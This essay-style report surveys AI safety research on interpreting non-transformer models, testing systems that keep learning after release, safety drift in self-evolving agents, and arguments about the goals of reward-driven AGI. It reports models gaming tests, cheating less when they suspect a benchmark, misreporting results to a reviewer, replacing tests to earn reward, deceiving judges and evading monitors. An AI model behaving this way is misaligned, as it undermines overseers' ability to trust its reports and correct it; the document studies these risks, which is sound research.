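A probe is a small classifier that reads one fact from a model's internal numbers. Training one requires labelled examples, such as statements marked true or false. Researchers run the model on each example and record the list of numbers $x$ at some layer. They then fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w \cdot x + b$ is high for true statements and low for false ones. The probe works only if the model stores the fact in a form that a formula this simple can detect.

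Steering changes a model's internal activations, $x$, while it runs. Researchers average $x$ over examples that show some behaviour and subtract the average over examples that don't, to get a direction $v$. Adding a multiple of $v$ to $x$ makes the behaviour more or less likely. This requires contrasting examples and a place in the network where an addition affects later computation. In a transformer, that place is the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its result. Many newer recurrent models also have a residual stream.

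Probes and steering find only what researchers already have in mind. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that finds recurring patterns, called features, without labels. It approximates $x$ by a sum of a few active features:

$$x \approx \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + c_i)$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction that stands for feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is how active the feature is. Training adjusts $b$, $c_i$, $d_i$ and $w_i$ to minimise

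$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty for using many features at once, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. Researchers then name each feature by looking at which inputs activate it. Neither formula depends on attention, tokens or text, so anyone can fit a sparse autoencoder to any network that produces lists of numbers. The resulting features won't necessarily mean anything to people.

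Circuit tracing depends on the architecture more than the other tools do, because it is meant to show which features caused which others. The usual version replaces the small network in each transformer layer with a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts the network's output from its input. It also freezes attention at the values it had for the input under study. The remaining operations between features only add and scale, so the input to a later feature splits exactly into contributions from earlier ones. A model that moves information around by some means other than attention needs a new version of this procedure.

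Some methods depend even more on the transformer. Attention maps show which earlier tokens an attention head (one of the parallel units that carry out the attention step) draws on, so a model without attention heads has none. Many studies also treat the next token, such as "yes" in reply to a harmful request, as a sign of what the model will do. Barez and colleagues point out that this approach does not fit text-diffusion models, which fill in several positions at once.

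### Recurrent and hybrid models

The first broad test, *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024), applied three interpretability methods developed for transformers to two recurrent designs, Mamba and RWKV. It compared a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model with BTLM, a transformer of similar size trained on the same data. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM, and it barely affected sycophancy or refusal in either. The tuned lens, which translates a middle layer's numbers into a guess at the next token, also worked on both recurrent designs.

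Their test of probes is closer to a safety problem. They trained versions of both models to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then fitted probes on easy questions that mentioned "Alice" and tested whether the probes could find the right answer to hard "Bob" questions. One kind of probe scored 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on the transformer, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. So the probes could often find the right answer when the model was giving a false one, and Mamba's recurrent design didn't prevent this. The study did not test circuit methods.

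Later that year Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, trained sparse autoencoders on Mamba and on Pythia, a transformer, both with well under 200 million parameters and trained on the same text. For each Pythia feature they looked for the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it best over a million tokens. They also made two comparisons that involved no change of architecture:

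| Where the matching features came from | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| The same Pythia model, with a retrained autoencoder | 0.81 |
| Another Pythia model, trained from a different random start | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

Changing the architecture thus reduced the match between features only slightly more than retraining the same architecture did. When the researchers compared individual neurons instead of features, they found almost no match. The features that matched best were mostly simple ones, such as those for particular words or punctuation marks, while complex features typically correlated at 0.3 to 0.8. A feature for something like deception would presumably be among the complex ones.

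They also studied how Mamba continues a repeated sequence, for instance by predicting B after "A B … A". A transformer does this mostly with two attention heads. Mamba uses much the same algorithm, but it stores the information about B one token late, in its running summary of the text. Someone who searched Mamba for the two attention heads would therefore miss the algorithm.

*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, 2026) adds little evidence that Mamba and Pythia learn similar features. It counts 99.98% of Mamba's features as aligned with a Pythia feature, but its cutoff for "aligned" is an overlap of only 0.35. The highest overlap it found was 0.41, so even the best pair was active together on fewer than half the tokens that activated either. The researchers chose the cutoff after seeing the scores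 and did not check how much random pairs overlap.

Researchers needed a new tool to study the memory of newer recurrent and hybrid models, which is a table of numbers instead of a list. Each token adds an update $k v^{\top}$, a table made by multiplying every entry of one list by every entry of another. An ordinary sparse autoencoder can approximate the whole memory table, but its features don't have the form of a single update, so researchers can't swap one in to see what it does. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) uses features that do have this form. Young tested them by replacing one of the model's own updates with the matching feature and comparing the effect on the final prediction with that of deleting the update. Replacement did better than deletion at 92.4% of 4,851 positions in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small hybrid model, and at 88.1% in a small Mamba-2 model.

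Doing better than deletion is a fairly weak test, and the same method failed it on a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, doing no better than chance in the layer tested. The similarity between features and the model's own updates also fell steadily as models grew, from 0.26 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.09 at 27 billion. When Young retrained the autoencoder from a different random start, fewer than 1% of the features reappeared. A tool that works on a small prototype of a new architecture may therefore fail on the large version that people worry about.

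### Diffusion models and world models

For text-diffusion models, the sparse autoencoder's equations stayed the same but the procedure around them changed. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had to choose whether to collect $x$ from blanked-out or visible positions, and had to steer at every step of the process that fills in the text. They tested Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B against ordinary language models of similar size and found interpretable features. They report that steering in the deep layers typically scored 2 to 10 times higher than in the ordinary models. This ratio overstates the advantage because the ordinary models sometimes scored close to zero. In one deep layer, the diffusion model scored 0.24 and the ordinary model 0.15, and in the deepest layer they scored 0.38 and −0.02.

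Circuit tracing took more work to adapt. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, applied it to FLUX.1, which makes images by removing noise in steps. Their transcoders had to take the current step into account, because otherwise the ones that handled the text prompt made twice the error or needed several times as many active features. The resulting diagrams were useful, since changing the features shown in them corrected a habitual colour more often than changing the target feature alone. But each diagram explains one feature at one step, takes about 40 minutes on an H100 chip, and covers only the first 16 of the model's 57 blocks. FLUX.1 is also still a transformer, with the residual stream that the method relies on.

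Nearly all these experiments change the layers or the order of generation but still train the model on human data, usually to predict text. They provide good evidence about hybrids and text-diffusion models, but little about a system that gets its abilities from reward and planning. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) cites studies of narrow systems of this kind, covering AlphaZero's chess knowledge, planning in a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, and memory in DreamerV3, an agent that learns by practising inside its own world model.

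*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) reports the most informative test for a planner. It studied LeWorldModel, which learns to predict video of a simulated running robot, without text or reward. A simple probe could read the robot's current speed from the model's internal numbers fairly well, with an $R^2$ of about 0.6, where 1 is perfect. When Vakalis applied a probe to the model's predictions of what different motor commands would do five steps later, the $R^2$ fell to between −3.4 and −6.3, much worse than assuming that the commands had no effect. Another world model, PreJEPA, did not fail this badly in any of five training runs.

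Either LeWorldModel predicts the effects of its actions badly, or it stores them in a form that a simple probe can't read. Both would be a problem for a safety monitor. A planner chooses actions by their predicted results, so the monitor most needs to read those predictions, and a probe that can read the current state may be useless for this. The right place to probe also varied. In DreamerV3, Vakalis could read the current state reliably from only one of the four internal quantities she tried.

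Many video models produce pictures of their predictions, which people can look at, but JEPA, the kind of world model LeCun prefers, predicts only its own internal numbers. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) calls the resulting difficulty of interpretation a "structural consequence" of the design. If a system also kept learning after release, its features could shift as its parameters changed, and researchers would have to keep refitting their tools.

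### Whether different systems form the same concepts

Researchers might be able to interpret a new system by translating its internal numbers into those of a language model they already understand, if the two represent the world in similar ways. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is that models' internal representations become more alike as the models become more capable, even when their architectures and data differ. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for this convergence "already overwhelming", though researchers disagree about what the models converge to.

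Embeddings are lists of numbers that summarise the meaning of a text, and two models can give the same text quite different embeddings. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a translator between two models' embeddings without any pairs of embeddings of the same text. The translator maps both sets into a shared space. Its training rewards translations that look like genuine embeddings from the target model, return to their starting point when translated back, and keep the distances between texts. For some pairs of models, it matched more than 8,000 shuffled embeddings to their counterparts without error.

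The method was much less reliable on unfamiliar material. On medical records, the share of correct matches ranged from 100% for the most similar models to 1% for one pair. All the models had transformer backbones. The researchers' conjecture covers only networks that share a training objective and a type of data, so it gives no reason to expect that their method could translate between a language model and brain-like AGI.

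Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that some of the evidence for convergence is a statistical artefact. If two unrelated models each represent an input with $d$ numbers, and researchers compare them on $n$ inputs, common measures of overall similarity give a score that grows roughly with $d/n$, so larger models look more alike by chance. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which favours deeper models. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the inputs to measure the score expected from chance alone. Most of the trend in overall similarity then disappeared, but the agreement about which inputs are close neighbours remained.

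Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting for the best match can itself remove a trend, so overall convergence is still an open question. They also find that the training procedure and objective determine which kinds of similarity appear reliably, which makes translation to a system with a different objective less promising.

A different objection comes from *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which compares language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Untrained models scored 0.864 for similarity and trained ones 0.612, so part of the resemblance comes from shared architecture rather than from learning about the same world. Gröger and colleagues consider this type of score inflated, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. The more important finding is that models resemble each other mostly in how they process their input, before they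 choose what to do. If that holds generally, a translator could help people see how a new system represents its input but might not reveal how it chooses what to do.

*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) calls the question largely unexplored for world models. The shortcut is plausible for successors that still learn from text, but mostly speculative for other systems.

### How long a rebuild would take

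The current tools for looking inside transformers took about eight years to develop. The transformer dates from 2017. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers were visualising attention by 2019, described the circuit for repeated sequences in 2022, and had sparse autoencoders working on models with billions of parameters by mid-2024. Circuit tracing in its current form followed in 2025.

Adapting the tools has been much faster than inventing them. Mamba appeared in December 2023, Paulo and colleagues published their tests four months later, and the first sparse autoencoders for it followed within a year. Researchers extended circuit tracing to image-diffusion models in a little over a year. They did not have to invent the ideas again, and some of those ideas, such as the 1990s work behind sparse autoencoders, are older than the transformer.

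These times are probably too optimistic for a new paradigm, because the models were small, anyone could download them, and most still had a residual stream. In Byrnes's scenario of a sudden rise, researchers would have at most two years, and outsiders might not get access to the system. The tools are also unfinished for transformers. Barez and colleagues note that training one kind of transcoder for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of GPU-hours, and they consider it intractable for the largest models.

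AI could do much of the work. *ADAG* (2026) presents software that traces a circuit, groups its features and describes the groups in words, and *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automates part of the labelling. How much time this saves depends on what remains for people to do. If a rebuild takes $T$ months and AI speeds up a share $a$ of the work by a factor of $s$, the new time is

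$$T\left(1 - a + \frac{a}{s}\right)$$

As a hypothetical example, a rebuild that would otherwise take 12 months would take about 3.4 months if AI did 80% of the work ten times faster. Even if AI did that 80% instantly, the rest would still take 2.4 months.

The slow part would probably be checking whether the rebuilt tools are accurate. AI can produce plausible descriptions of features very quickly, but *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) warns that automatic scores of these descriptions can be just as good for an untrained network. Barez and colleagues also report that AI agents investigating a model have so far gained no clear advantage from tools that read its internal numbers over simply questioning it.

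The "Bob" experiment suggests a better check, which is to train a known fault into the new system and see whether the tools find it. AI could run this check many times. Developers could start with small early versions, as long as they gave interpretability researchers access to them, and repeat the check at each larger size to catch the kind of failure Young found.

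## Testing a new kind of AI and getting help from today's models

Black-box tests need much less rebuilding for a new architecture than interpretability tools do, because they measure only what a system does. To find out whether an AI can break into a computer network, for example, testers put it on a practice network and see how far it gets. This test works whether or not the AI uses attention, tokens or a chain of thought. A new system that could read and use a computer could take many existing tests unchanged, though one that watched video and moved a robot would need tasks in another form.

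### From a test result to real behaviour

Much of the software around the tests would carry over too, such as programs that automatically put a model through thousands of scenarios. Many experimental designs would also carry over. In one, researchers train a hidden aim into a model and challenge a second team to find it. In another, they let a model learn on tasks where it can cheat, then check whether it starts to misbehave elsewhere. Language models could do most of the reprogramming for a new system. This is a good reason to think current safety research would keep some of its value after a change of paradigm, provided that people can train the new system to do particular things and that it isn't already far beyond human ability.

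The weak point of testing is the inference from test results to behaviour in real use. That inference is fairly safe for a test of ability, at least when the system succeeds, because an AI that breaks into a practice network can break into networks, whatever its architecture. A test of aims or character relies on a pattern researchers have seen in language models, in which certain answers in the test predict certain behaviour later. A system that generalises differently from its training may not follow that pattern.

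Suppose that 20% of language models flatter users in a harmful way, and that a test flags 80% of these and 10% of the rest. A model that passes then has about a 5% chance of being a flatterer. If 20% of systems with a new architecture also flattered users, but the test flagged 10% of them whether or not they did, a pass would leave the chance at 20% and the test would be useless. Researchers could check for this problem by training some copies of a new system to flatter users and seeing whether the test flags them. But a fault that is trained in deliberately may show up differently from one that arises by itself.

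### When the system keeps changing after the test

Tests also assume that the system tested is the system people use. This is roughly true of language models, because developers freeze the parameters before release. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, write a system's output $y$ as a draw from a probability distribution:

$$y \sim p(\,\cdot \mid z, x)$$

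Here $x$ is the request and $z$ is the system's internal state. A frozen system always starts from the same $z$, but in a system that learns after release, each experience changes $z$, so the same request can get a different response a week later. Some products already do this in a limited way by saving notes between conversations, and changing the parameters would go further.

Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) uses a coding assistant as its example. A version with invented numbers shows how quickly a test result could become outdated. On Monday, testers ask the assistant to write working attacks on 50 known software flaws. It writes four, which is below the developer's safety limit of ten. From Tuesday to Thursday, a security firm uses it to look for holes in the firm's own products and corrects its mistakes. By Friday, it can write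 15 of the attacks. Nobody misused it, and Monday's result was accurate at the time. Byrnes similarly argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that a brain-like AGI might fail to understand something during a test and work it out later.

Its willingness to refuse could also change. Many people who object to a refusal have a legitimate reason for their request. According to Oxford AIGI, a system that learns from user satisfaction could therefore start giving in whenever someone objects.

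Continued learning also undermines a basic experimental method. Researchers can give a frozen model the same prompt a hundred times, change one word and try another hundred, knowing that the model itself has not changed. With a system that keeps learning, each trial would affect the next. Researchers could restore a saved copy before every trial, but their results would then describe that copy and not the copies in use, which would have since changed in different ways.

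Such results would still have some value. People who know a colleague well can usually predict how she will behave next month, even though she learns something every day. They would be less sure how ten years in a new profession would change her, and companies would want AGI because it could learn new professions.

### Safety training that wears off

Experiments on language models suggest that even harmless experience can weaken safety training. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested several ways a model can learn from its own work. In one experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters invented coding problems and trained itself to solve them. Over 200 training steps, it gave safe responses to harmful requests less and less often, although its training data contained nothing explicitly harmful.

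In another experiment, a much larger coding model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, spent three rounds solving software problems and summarising the strategies that worked, while its parameters stayed fixed. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% before this to 54.4% with the summaries in its prompt. The share of requests for which it successfully produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

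*SEABench* (2026) objects that before-and-after comparisons of this kind don't establish that the learning caused the failures. A longer prompt might by itself make a model more careless, for instance. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, checked for this. Their agents did harmless tasks on practice websites and saved notes on how to complete them. The researchers then gave the agents harmful tasks, with relevant notes added to the prompt. For comparison, they replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. The table gives the share of harmful browser tasks that each agent carried out:

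| Model | Before learning | With its notes | With a longer prompt but no notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

So the effect came from the content of the notes and hardly at all from the length of the prompt. The notes described how to complete tasks but never when to refuse. When Zhao and colleagues also let agents save examples of refusals, the agents did less harm but turned down more harmless requests.

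Some of the increase in unsafe responses reflects greater ability rather than less caution. In a second set of tests, which used household tasks, between 18% and 39% of the newly unsafe responses happened mainly because the notes had fixed the agent's formatting. Those agents had seemed safe before because they couldn't complete the task.

These are all language models, and in most of the experiments only their notes changed, so the results are weak evidence of how fast a brain-like system would drift. But the likely cause of the drift, rewarding finished work without rewarding restraint, could affect any system that learns on the job.

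### Freezing, retesting and limiting what a system learns

The simplest reply is that a developer could let one copy learn in private, then freeze it, test it and release it while the next copy learns. This is close to how companies update language models now, and it would work with any architecture. But a frozen copy could not master a new job while doing it, and Byrnes thinks that ability is much of what separates AGI from a language model, so a company that released an unfrozen version would have the better product.

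Regular retesting would allow AIs to do some learning while in use, though it could be expensive. If 100,000 customers each had their own version and a full set of tests took ten hours on one chip, weekly tests would keep about 6,000 chips constantly busy. Testing a random sample is much cheaper. If 1% of the versions had become dangerous, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only one version in 100,000 had become dangerous, the chance of including it would be 0.3%, and that one version might be enough to cause a disaster.

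Change can also be sudden. Shao and colleagues ran a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested its safety every ten. It seemed stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and apparently concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. The test had only ten questions, so the exact pattern is uncertain, but a monthly check could easily miss a change like this until after it had caused harm.

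Oxford AIGI adds that a system that learns from everything would also learn from its tests, and might learn to pass them. Testers could avoid this by testing a copy and deleting it afterwards. They could also give the copy a few weeks to study before the test, to find out what it could become. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose something similar on a larger scale. Copies would learn from simulated users, testers would pause the learning at intervals to measure them, and a monitor would use the results to forecast which real copies were likely to develop problems. They admit that this may fail. Tiny differences in experience might grow into large differences in behaviour, as tiny disturbances do in the weather. A system might also have several stable patterns of behaviour, and the simulations might reach only the harmless ones.

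Developers could also limit the learning itself, by capping how far a system may drift from the tested version, keeping its safety-related parts fixed, or returning it to an earlier state when its behaviour becomes hard to predict. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* favours storing what a system learns as text, which people can read and delete. Nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the parameters. Readable notes don't fully solve the problem, though. Each note in Zhao's experiments was readable and harmless on its own, so a filter for dangerous content would have let them through.

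The same essay points out that safety training currently comes near the end of a model's training, which makes it the last major influence on the model's behavior. If a system learned on the job, its work would become the last influence instead. Developers might respond by adding a little safety training every day. Shao and colleagues tried a single round of extra safety training on a self-trained model, and its rate of safe responses rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before self-training. Daily training might do better because there would be less to undo each time.

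### Models that recognise tests

Even without learning after release, language models have started to undermine tests. According to METR's *Notes* for November 2026, researchers examined 19 tests of alignment and 36 of ability, and found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. The models often notice that an environment looks fake or that a task is a trap. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within months.

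A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would anywhere else, so the important measurement is how much its behaviour changes. Anthropic looked for signs of test awareness in its models' internal numbers. In 43% of its audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge connected such signs to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company says little about whether test awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

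A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The author calls the result very tentative because the work took a couple of days and the comparison covers one environment.

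If those rates held generally, testers would measure a cheating rate of about 20% for a model that suspected half of its tests, even though it cheated 34% of the time when it suspected nothing. They could correct for this if they knew how often the model was suspicious. With language models, they can look for suspicion in the chain of thought or the internal numbers. With a new architecture, they might not be able to do either at first.

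Taylor and colleagues think this kind of gaming already threatens some audits, so staying with language models wouldn't avoid the problem. A new paradigm could even be less prone to it for a while. Language models can learn about AI testing from their training data, whereas a system that learned without human text would have to discover that tests exist. If it kept learning after release, it would have many chances to discover this.

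### Help from language models

Language models could also make a new kind of AI safer by running experiments, looking for faults in its training and watching what it does. A frozen language model has an advantage as a monitor because it stays the same while the new system changes. However, the new system must not see the monitor's verdicts, because it could learn from them how to evade the monitor.

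Byrnes thinks that help from the new AI itself would come too late. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that once such a system was good enough to contribute to alignment research, turning it into superintelligence would take only a little more trial and error, while aligning it would still take difficult conceptual work. Relying on its help is also circular, because an AI with bad aims would have no motive to solve the problem. At best it would try to impress people, who have often been impressed by wrong ideas about alignment.

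The AIs that help people test a new kind of AI need not be of that kind themselves. If language models come first, very capable ones will be available before the new system can do anything useful. Byrnes welcomes their help but expects it to be as modest here as in the search for a new paradigm. Language models' recent results in mathematics suggest that they could do more than he expects, but METR found them poor at designing tests of AI, which is the kind of help people would need.

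The helpers also have to be honest about work that is hard to check, and the evidence on this is worrying. Fable 5.2 misreported numbers in its own code, and peralice, who was reviewing its results, at first believed the model's account of its solutions and thought the grading software had flagged it by mistake. A false claim about whether a new system is aligned could be much harder to catch than a wrong number.

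Language models would speed up work on the new AI's abilities too. Suppose the new AI would otherwise arrive in $T$ years, and language models make research on its abilities $c$ times faster and research on its safety $s$ times faster. The safety work done in time, measured in years at the old pace, is

$$\frac{s\,T}{c}$$

Suppose a new kind of AI would take six years to build without language models, and language models make capability research three times as fast and safety research twice as fast. The new AI would then arrive in two years, and people would get four years' worth of safety work done instead of six. Language models help only if they speed up safety research more than capability research, or if companies direct more of them to safety. Companies could already assign many more skilled people to the safety of systems that learn from reward, but they mostly don't, and cheaper researchers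 would not change their priorities.

Byrnes therefore has to assume that language models will stay poor at conceptual research, and that very little separates a useful new AI from a superintelligent one. Optimists have to assume that language models will become good at such research while remaining honest about it, and that somebody will use them on the new system early enough. Researchers could test part of this disagreement now by planting faults in small agents that learn from reward, without any human text, and seeing whether language models can find, explain and fix the faults.

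## Whether AI that does not learn by imitating people would have worse goals

How much safety work a new kind of AI needs depends partly on the goals it would have if nobody took special care over them. Byrnes expects those goals to be terrible. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), the sequel to his essay on sudden progress, he argues that brain-like AGI would be indifferent to whether people live or die unless researchers first invent a way to prevent it. Yet he also thinks that today's language models are mostly as nice as they seem. One argument leads him to both views:

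1. Language models get nearly all their ability from imitating people, and human motives come along with the behaviour.
2. A system that gets its ability from reward and planning learns facts about people without taking on their motives.
3. Its motives come from its reward, and nobody knows how to write a reward that would make it care about people.
4. So it would treat people like anything else in its surroundings, as things to use or get around.

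### How pretraining passes on human behaviour

Pretraining makes a language model more likely to write what people wrote in the same context. Byrnes calls this the "magical transmutation of observations into behavior" and thinks nothing like it happens in a brain. Listening to someone improves a person's predictions of sounds, but speaking requires commands to the muscles of the mouth, and the brain has no direct way to turn those predictions into commands. People imitate each other only when they want to. A teenager may take up skateboarding because someone she admires does it, or avoid it because someone she despises does.

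His main example is a man called Ahmed in a queue. An observer with no social instincts would learn that Ahmed wants ice cream, that people who wait a few minutes get some, and that nobody minds. She may join the queue if she likes ice cream, but seeing Ahmed there doesn't make queueing seem right to her or make her care whether he gets any. Understanding his wishes doesn't change this, since hunters and soldiers use the same kind of understanding against those they mean to kill. Most people react differently because they have an innate drive to fit in, and they may feel sorry for Ahmed if he looks sad.

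Brain-like AGI would resemble the observer without social instincts. It would behave well as long as this served its goals, so its good behaviour would be poor evidence of good motives. Good behaviour is better evidence in a language model, because language models learn by imitating human writing, in which people seldom use kindness to further a hidden plan.

Byrnes divides a pretrained model's behaviour into three parts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% is sincerely nice, 2% is nice only until a chance to betray someone arises, and 38% is rude or incoherent. Training on human feedback removes most of the rude and incoherent part. Raters cannot tell the two kinds of niceness apart, so both grow, to about 97% and 3%, and the ratio between them stays at 30 to 1. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers then rewards success however the model achieves it, which Byrnes expects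 to favour the treacherous part. A system that never learned from human text would not start with that favourable ratio.

### How much ability comes from imitation

Byrnes estimates that 99% of a language model's competent behaviour comes from imitation. He supports this with an example he calls somewhat made-up, the chance that a model responds correctly when asked for a difficult proof. The first two columns below are his guesses, and the others follow from them.

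| Stage | Chance of a correct proof | Improvement on the stage before | Share of the total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | $10^{-50}$ | | |
| After pretraining | 0.1% | $10^{47}$-fold | 95% |
| After training on feedback | 1% | 10-fold | 2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 30% | 30-fold | 3% |

So even by his own guesses, the share is 95%. The log scale is a reasonable way to measure how much of the search for a correct proof each stage did, but a poor way to measure how much each stage can change a model's behaviour. The last two stages together make the proof 300 times as likely. If they also made some form of cheating 300 times as likely, cheating that appeared in one in a thousand attempts after pretraining would end up appearing in 30% of them. A model could therefore get nearly all its ability from human writing and still behave badly.

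Language models are also becoming more like reward-driven AI. In 2025 Byrnes thought reinforcement learning changed a model's parameters much less than pretraining did, but Genewein and colleagues have since reported that the later stages of training are starting to use more compute than pretraining. Byrnes accepts that his rule may stop holding, and says people should worry more about language models if it does.

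In his February 2026 essay, *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), he argues that only planning towards goals can take an AI far beyond human knowledge, so a language model that got that far would have lost the protection that imitation gives. If so, brain-like AGI would have much worse goals than today's language models, but perhaps not much worse than a language model of equal ability.

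Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. He thinks that to build up new sciences as humanity did, they would have to choose which ideas to keep by their results, and that the influence of human text would fade century by century. A commenter replies that people also choose ideas by results, and that their social instincts keep most of them from becoming ruthless. A model that had copied those instincts might keep them while it learned to plan. The dispute is largely about whether human motives survive the training that makes a model superhuman.

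### Why a reward written in code brings back the literal genie

Before language models became dominant, researchers had collected many cases in which a program trained by reinforcement learning did what it was rewarded for instead of what people intended. One program avoided losing at Tetris by pausing the game forever. A program rewarded for writing code that passes tests can also earn the reward by replacing the tests with ones that always pass.

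Language models made the problem of AI exploiting loopholes in its instructions seem outdated. As Byrnes notes in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), a language model asked to remove the memory leaks from a file will usually not return an empty file, even though an empty file has no leaks. The model has learned from human writing what people mean by such requests. Brain-like AGI might understand the request just as well, but it could know what people want without wanting the same thing, because its goals would depend on its reward. Developers also want AI to find solutions they haven't thought of, and a search for such solutions will also find loopholes they didn't anticipate.

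An obvious reply is to replace the code with a judge. Developers could train a network on examples of good and bad behaviour, or have a language model read instructions in plain English and score what the new system does. Byrnes answers that judges of this kind work for language models because the training changes the model only slightly. Developers often choose the new model $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[R(y)\right]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

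Here $R(y)$ is the judge's score for an output $y$, and $\pi_0$ is the model before this stage of training. The second term, called a KL penalty, grows as the outputs of the model being trained diverge from those of $\pi_0$, and $\beta$ sets its strength. Brain-like AGI would start with no useful behaviour to stay close to, so all its useful behaviour would have to come from training on the reward.

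A harder search also finds more of the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge overrates one plan in 10,000. An agent that compares ten plans has a 0.1% chance of finding one it overrates, while an agent that compares 100,000 is almost certain to. A language model trained too hard to score well with its judge may just print "bean" over and over. Byrnes expects a capable planner to exploit the judge's mistakes with plans that work in the real world, such as deceiving the judge. A judge can punish only the misconduct it notices, so training may teach the system to avoid getting caught.

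This is a good reason to distrust a fixed judge, but developers could correct the judge as they found its mistakes. That would be easiest if the new AI improved gradually and its early mistakes were harmless, though Byrnes expects neither.

### The case that imitators are safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would let everyone die if they had it. An AI that did both would be a very bad imitation of a person, so training that makes an AI a good imitator should make such behaviour very unlikely.

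Most of Cohen and Hutter's paper responds to six arguments that an AI trained to imitate people would still be dangerous. In one, a planner hidden inside the model imitates people during training so that training does not change it, then pursues its own goals after release. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a model must also contain a part that works out what a person would do. During training, the planner only approves that part's answer, which adds nothing to the prediction. Training would therefore tend to replace the planner with something simpler or reuse its parameters to improve the predictions. They admit that this argument is not conclusive, and that it becomes more complicated if the architecture uses the same parameters in several places, as looped transformers do.

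An earlier theorem gives the general idea some support. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, study an imitator that can ask its human demonstrator what to do. For any event that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout, they prove an upper limit on its probability with the imitator in charge. They also show that the imitator soon needs to ask very little.

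The argument is weakest where an imitator has more power than the people it copies. No one has ever been able to run a million fast copies of themselves, so history is a poor guide to how people, or good imitations of them, would use that ability.

It also doesn't cover the language models that companies sell. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, describe all leading language models as reinforcement learning agents that a KL penalty keeps close to a model that only predicts. They show that this penalty does not reliably control an advanced agent if the predictor is Bayesian, meaning that it weighs many hypotheses about whoever it imitates. Under the formula above, the penalty for always doing what the original model would do once in a thousand times is only $\beta \ln 1000$, or about $6.9\beta$, so the agent will do it whenever the extra reward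 is larger than that.

### Whether current models are evidence about AGI

Thane Ruthenis goes further than Byrnes in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023). He thought language models would stay safe even if developers made them a thousand times larger with the same training method. But he thought they were safe, and fell short of AGI, because they did not privately search for actions that would achieve their goals. A developer who removed this limit would also remove the safety. The change might look like a minor improvement to the architecture, so nobody would reconsider the belief that such systems are safe.

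A commenter objected that language models might do their dangerous planning only in written reasoning, and that researchers could learn a lot by deliberately building misaligned models and studying them. Ruthenis conceded that his title might be inaccurate but mostly stood by it.

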